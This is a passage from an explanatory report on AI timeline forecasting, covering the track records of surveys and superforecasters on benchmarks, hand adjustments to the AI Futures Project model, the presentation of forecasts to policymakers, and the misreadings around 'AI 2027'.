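The AI Digest respondents did much better on benchmarks. Besides the three benchmarks in the earlier table, they predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest mistake was expecting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion at the end of 2025, when it was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the error, but even tripling the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

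People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on these questions than people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. So a good one-year forecaster may deserve more trust about next year's benchmarks, but this record gives little reason to trust their date for human-level AI.

### How few tests this makes

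The two surveys, the tournament and the panel cover ten resolved questions about AI benchmarks or competitions: four from the tournament, five from AI Digest and one from the panel. The model's three forecasts are for benchmarks already included in AI Digest's five. METR's trend adds one long-term prediction, which has been checked several times.

These are far fewer than 11 independent tests. If the tournament's four questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen. But better language models drove all of them. If the outcomes always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the Olympiad result. The chance lies somewhere between these two figures, but the forecasts do not show where.

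*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes an earlier set of forecasts that also badly underestimated progress, with outcomes far into the upper tails of the predicted distributions. The tournament also used its two most notable benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. These older forecasts confirm that the underestimate was widespread, but they add little else because they concern the same surge in language models.

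The direct comparison between a model and a crowd is even smaller. It covers three benchmarks, and the model and the crowd were each closer on at least one. Even if one had been closer on all three, that would be weak evidence, because one of two equally good forecasters would do so a quarter of the time by chance. If one method is closer 70% of the time, it would take about 50 independent questions to show this reliably. None of the resolved questions tests a forecast of AGI or an automated coder.

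Expert panels and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks over one to three years, and simple trend extrapolation has been at least as accurate as most individual forecasters. Extrapolation has a much longer record in Farmer and Lafond's tests on other technologies, but those forecasts were mostly of costs and extended at most 20 years ahead.

### What each side adds

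A model's main advantage is that other people can rerun it and find its mistakes, as titotal did with the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also argues that combining many considerations is hard without a quantitative framework, and that building one helps identify which arguments matter most.

Human judges can use evidence that has no long data series. For example, an expert may know that a company has changed its training method, that a new data centre is late or that a government is considering export controls. Such knowledge can also mislead. On Cybench, some AI Digest respondents predicted low scores because they thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. The companies published them anyway, and the crowd's forecast was 20 points too low.

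People are also harder to test on past events, because someone forecasting 2023 today already knows what happened. AI forecasters are more like growth models in this respect. The Hindustan Times describes start-ups that give their systems only information from before a certain date, then compare how well different instructions work on questions with known answers. This makes the forecasts repeatable, although the underlying language model may have learned some of the answers in training.

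Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this consistency strengthens the signal. The consistency would be strong evidence if the methods were independent. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that AGI is near, and each method is three times as likely to give an early date if AGI is near as if it is not. One early date raises the probability to 75%, and a second independent one raises it to 90%. If the second group of forecasters took their date from the first, the probability should stay at 75%.

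Model-based forecasts and human judgement draw on much of the same evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted METR's time horizon directly. The AI Futures Project's model also uses METR's series, and its authors used their judgement to set the curve, the threshold for an automated coder and most other inputs. When Ajeya Cotra forecast an ECI score of 169 for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the record was 154 and had been growing at 15.5 points a year, so her forecast almost exactly matched the trend. By mid-November the record was 174, which showed that both her forecast and the trend were too low.

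Individual forecasters also tend to revise their dates together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks people who regularly publish AGI timelines. In 2025 only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. They may all have been responding sensibly to the same news, but their revisions are not independent evidence.

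Disagreement can be more useful than agreement. The panel expects an 8-hour horizon in 2030, while the trend puts it in 2027. Asking why the dates differ could reveal a bottleneck missing from the trend or a habit of caution among the experts.

### Adjusting a model by hand

An all-things-considered forecast starts from a model's output and adjusts it for what the model leaves out. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved the forecast date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032.

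His main reasons were unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data. He expects unknown flaws to delay the milestone more often than they hasten it. The model also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. He guesses that modelling data separately would make the forecast a little later, at least if companies can't rely fully on AI-generated data.

The adjustment affects the tail much more than the median. He moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, while his 10th percentile is mid-2027. If an unknown flaw could make the whole approach wrong, extending the tail expresses that doubt better than adding a year and a half to every date.

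A forecaster can make such an adjustment explicit by giving the flaw its own probability. Suppose a model gives a 59% chance of an automated coder by mid-2032. If the forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance of a flaw that would push the date beyond then, the adjusted probability is 0.85 × 59% ≈ 50%, and mid-2032 becomes the median. Other people can then argue about the 15%. These numbers are illustrative, and Lifland did not say he used this calculation.

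For the period after the automated coder, he adjusted in the opposite direction, raising the chance of superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30% and within three years from 43% to 60%. The model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up progress, so its omissions are not always a reason to forecast a later date. He also thinks that companies with huge amounts of AI labour would choose research that needs fewer computing experiments.

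Lifland was more willing to adjust the model's forecast because he thought an earlier adjustment had worked. The previous model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, while he said 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. But no superhuman coder had arrived, so he was judging one forecast by another rather than by an outcome. The comparison soon changed, as he and Kokotajlo moved their dates earlier again in early 2026, which FutureSearch (2026) links to rapid progress at Anthropic.

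In December 2025, Kokotajlo felt that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, but the model gave later dates. His intuition came from the enormous progress of the previous five years, including a year of rapid gains in AI coding, and from seeing AI overcome one supposed limitation after another. Two possible obstacles still seemed serious to him: learning continuously from experience and learning from as little data as people do. He mostly followed the model because he thought his intuition was probably wrong, though he still gave his intuition some weight. He said he trusted the model less about what happens after the automated coder than about when it arrives.

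Kokotajlo's judgement is on both sides of that clash, since he chose many of the model's inputs himself. The model's output follows from his answers to many small questions, while his intuition is a direct answer to the large one. If the two differ, he can look for the input responsible. But if he just changed inputs until the output matched his intuition, the model would be useless as a check.

### Keeping a record that someone can score

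If a forecaster publishes only the final date, readers can't tell whether adjusting the model's output helped. The record should include the model's version and inputs, its unadjusted output, the adjusted forecast and the date of each. It should also list each reason for the adjustment separately, with a rough estimate of how far it moved the forecast, such as "data shortages: six months later". Lifland published a supplement listing the adjustments he considered.

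The exact date of a forecast can matter because the available evidence can change within weeks. Cotra registered her predictions for 2025 on 13 December 2024. About a week later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored roughly 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. AI Digest updated the reference scores in its survey several weeks after the survey launched, so early and late respondents had seen different evidence.

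An automated coder may be years away, so the forecaster also needs questions that will resolve sooner. A forecaster who expects a later date because of a data shortage, for example, should also expect slower progress next year on some measurable task. The forecaster can write down the model's probability and the adjusted probability before the result on that task is known, then compare their Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better.

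Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a benchmark record will pass a certain level within a year, and the forecaster lowers it to 75%. If the record passes that level, the model scores 0.01 and the forecaster 0.06. If it does not, they score 0.81 and 0.56. Over many questions like this, the adjustment improves the average score if the events happen less than 82.5% of the time, halfway between the two probabilities. It would take several dozen independent questions to tell whether they happen less often than that.

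Percentiles allow another check, because about 60% of outcomes should fall between a forecaster's 20th and 80th percentiles. If far fewer do, the ranges are too narrow, and if most of the outcomes outside the ranges are above them, the forecaster has been underestimating progress. For the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours, and an 80th percentile too long for METR to measure accurately, probably around 40 hours. The reported 40 hours for Astra would be right at the upper edge of her range.

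## Reporting the forecast

A dated record is enough for someone to score a forecast years later. Readers who have to act on the forecast now, or want to dispute it, also need to see how the forecaster reached it. They need to know:

- The milestone, defined closely enough that two people would agree on whether it has happened. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that outsiders may be slow to settle a prediction about systems that a company keeps in-house.
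- The measure, its version and the date of the latest reading. In Costa's comparison, changing the version of METR's tests was enough to shorten a doubling time.
- The curves the forecaster tried, including the rejected ones and the reason for each rejection. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a plateau failed a test or nobody considered one.
- The weight on each curve, and whether it came from data or judgement.
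- The conditions. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". If a forecast of 41% assumes no long halt, a reader who sees a 20% chance of one should lower it to 33%.
- The result under each curve, the combined result and any adjustment by hand, as separate numbers.

Reporting each curve's result separately lets readers apply their own views about the curves. In the earlier mixture of three curves, the chance of a 250,000-hour time horizon within 48 months was 41%. Someone who rules out the accelerating curve can drop it, rescale the other two weights and get 17%.

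### One forecast in six forms

Few forecasts reach policymakers with all of this attached. What they usually get is one of six forms:

| Form | What a policymaker gains | What a policymaker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Single date | A deadline that is easy to remember | How likely the date is, and the chance of early arrival |
| Median with a range | The centre and spread in one line | The reason for the spread, and often the chance of never |
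| Fan chart (shaded ranges around a central line) | Levels to compare with each new measurement | The curve behind each path |
| Cumulative probability curve | The chance of arrival by any deadline | The separate groups of dates behind the total |
| Separate scenarios | Concrete situations for testing a plan | The probability of each, unless the author gives it |
| Interactive model | Results under the policymaker's own assumptions | A clear statement of what the forecaster believes |

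The mixture shows how much these losses matter. The next table gives the chance that the horizon has reached 250,000 hours by each month.

| Month | Exponential (weight 50%) | Accelerating (30%) | Plateau (20%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0% | 15% | 0% | 4% |
| 36 | 3% | 72% | 0% | 23% |
| 48 | 24% | 96% | 0% | 41% |
| 60 | 57% | Over 99% | 0% | 58% |
| 72 | 82% | Over 99% | 0% | 71% |
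| 120 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 0% | 80% |

The combined median is 54 months, but only 18% of all runs arrive within six months of it. Arrivals cluster around month 31 on the accelerating curve and around month 57 on the exponential curve, and a fifth of the runs never arrive.

A second forecaster could get the same median from an exponential alone, with a doubling time of 3.8 months and the same spread. That forecast gives a 5% chance of arrival within 36 months, compared with 23% for the mixture, and assigns zero probability to arrival never happening. The two forecasts differ greatly for an official whose safeguards take three years to build.

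Adding a range helps, but a narrow one can leave out the plateau. The middle 50% of the mixture extends from month 37 to month 79 and excludes the plateau, while the middle 80% extends from month 28 to never. If the forecaster drops the runs that plateau without saying so, the result is a tidy median of 48 months with an 80% range of 27 to 74 months.

A cumulative curve shows the chance that the event never happens, because it flattens out at 80%. But it doesn't show the two clusters. Between months 24 and 60, the combined probability rises by about 18 percentage points every year, so the line looks almost straight. Drawing a separate line for each growth curve on the same chart makes the clusters visible.

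A fan chart is less suitable here. By month 36, about a tenth of all runs have passed the date when the accelerating curve becomes infinite, so the top of an 80% band goes off the chart. The bottom of the band depends on the plateau's exact ceiling, which the forecaster would have to make up, whereas the arrival dates require only that the ceiling is below 250,000 hours.

### The year in the title of AI 2027

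*AI 2027* shows how a single year can mislead readers about a forecast. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on it. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team, including Alexander, had later medians. He suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

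The most likely year in a forecast can still have a low probability. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, describes Kokotajlo's more recent distribution for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

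The most likely year can also change for trivial reasons. If the three-curve example starts in February 2026, arrival has about an 18% chance of falling in each of 2028, 2029 and 2030. Shifting one or two percentage points of weight between the growing curves can change which year is most likely.

After the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its prediction. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the articles for comparing the old most likely year with a new median, or with the new model's output when every input is at its median. Kokotajlo's most likely year moved by about one year, from 2027 to 2028, and his median for AGI moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing his old most likely year with his new median makes the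 revision look like three and a half years.

When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but some articles also implied that they had been confident about 2027. The project concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, so a reader who knew only the title would have had to search for them.

The project's interactive website caused another misunderstanding. It opened with Lifland's median inputs, and newspapers attributed the resulting dates to Kokotajlo, although a note on the page named Lifland. The project has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. Visitors to an interactive model will often quote the first result they see, so the forecaster should choose carefully which result to show first.

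The scenario format adds a difficulty because a story needs details. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors chose what they thought most likely on the large questions but had to fill in many specifics that they considered unlikely. He put the chance of the particular goals they gave the story's AI systems at perhaps 10% or 20%. If a story has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all are right is about 11%. Such a story can show a policymaker how one event might lead to another, but the policymaker should not expect the whole sequence to happen.

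### A graph that the model did not produce

A chart can mislead in a similar way if readers assume the model produced it. titotal investigated a graph of rising time horizons that appeared beside the *AI 2027* story. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared updated versions of the graph. Alexander called it "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo noted that a new AI system fitted the curve, though he warned that it was far too early to tell.

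No version of the model had produced that curve. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. In the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and the forecast date is very sensitive to that number. The original graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve look like a better fit. The authors told titotal that the horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too short to be meaningful.

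Lifland then plotted real simulations, choosing only those in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. He agreed that the published graph did not represent these simulations. He and Kokotajlo apologised and promised to correct it in future communications.

A data point can't support a model by landing on a curve that the model did not generate, so the complaint holds even though everyone involved called the new data point weak evidence. Forecasters can avoid the problem by plotting the model's output directly and stating in the caption the model version, the inputs and who chose them. If a curve is only a sketch, they should say so in the caption.

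### Four scenarios without probabilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach to a named year. More than 100 independent experts contributed to it, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It presents four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, and calls all of them plausible:

- Progress stalls. AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of help.
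- Progress slows. They are useful assistants that can correct some of their own errors.
- Progress continues. They complete many professional tasks that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates. They match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own.

The report gives none of these a probability, although the same chapter quotes probabilities for narrower questions. For example, it cites a pilot study on whether six years of AI progress could soon be compressed into two. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

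Leaving out the probabilities is useful in a document of this kind because people who disagree about the chance of a plateau can still agree that it is possible, and governments can check a plan against all four outcomes. The report recommends contingency planning across several scenarios.

However, officials also have to decide how much to spend on each contingency. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm, but only if progress accelerates. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. Officials can't work out from the four scenarios whether the chance is that high, so supporters and opponents of the safeguard could both cite them. Ord worries that ministers will respond to a wide range of dates by choosing whichever one they prefer. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting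 next year and carries on as if it won't.

A scenario's name can also imply a forecast. The report describes the 80% time horizon as doubling every seven months. From Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, a working month is 5.8 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in the second half of 2029, which fits the "progress continues" scenario. At four months per doubling, it would get there by early 2028. This comparison is rough, but a reader still needs to know which trend is supposed to continue.

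### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters may prefer a single date because they fear a range will make them look ignorant. Experiments on other topics suggest this fear is exaggerated. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports on 10,519 people who saw COVID-19 statistics either with or without a numerical range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

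Strong opinions about a topic may not change how an audience reacts to uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website. They expressed uncertainty in words and numerical ranges, in texts that resembled news articles on topics including climate change and immigration. People's prior beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

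Neither study tested AI forecasts, and a range around a current statistic is easier to accept than a forecast that runs from next year to after 2050. Readers can also trust a range without understanding it. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear a median of "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years". He imagines a policymaker who understands Kokotajlo's distribution replying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord considers this reply a better summary than "4 years", even though it understates how much information the distribution contains. This is his judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is a good reason to state the chance of arrival by a few useful deadlines as well as the median.

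A short public statement can't include every rejected curve, which can go in a linked appendix. It can include the assumptions that change the answer most. With February 2026 as the starting date, the three-curve example could read:

There is a 41% chance that an AI system will reach a time horizon of 250,000 hours by February 2030, assuming that no war, export ban or agreed halt interrupts development. The forecast starts from METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (50% success, Time Horizon 1.1). The chance is 24% if the horizon keeps doubling about every four months (weight 50%), 96% if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (weight 30%), and zero if growth levels off first (weight 20%). The forecaster chose these weights by judgement. The median date is August 2030, but there is a 20% chance that the horizon never reaches 250,000 hours.
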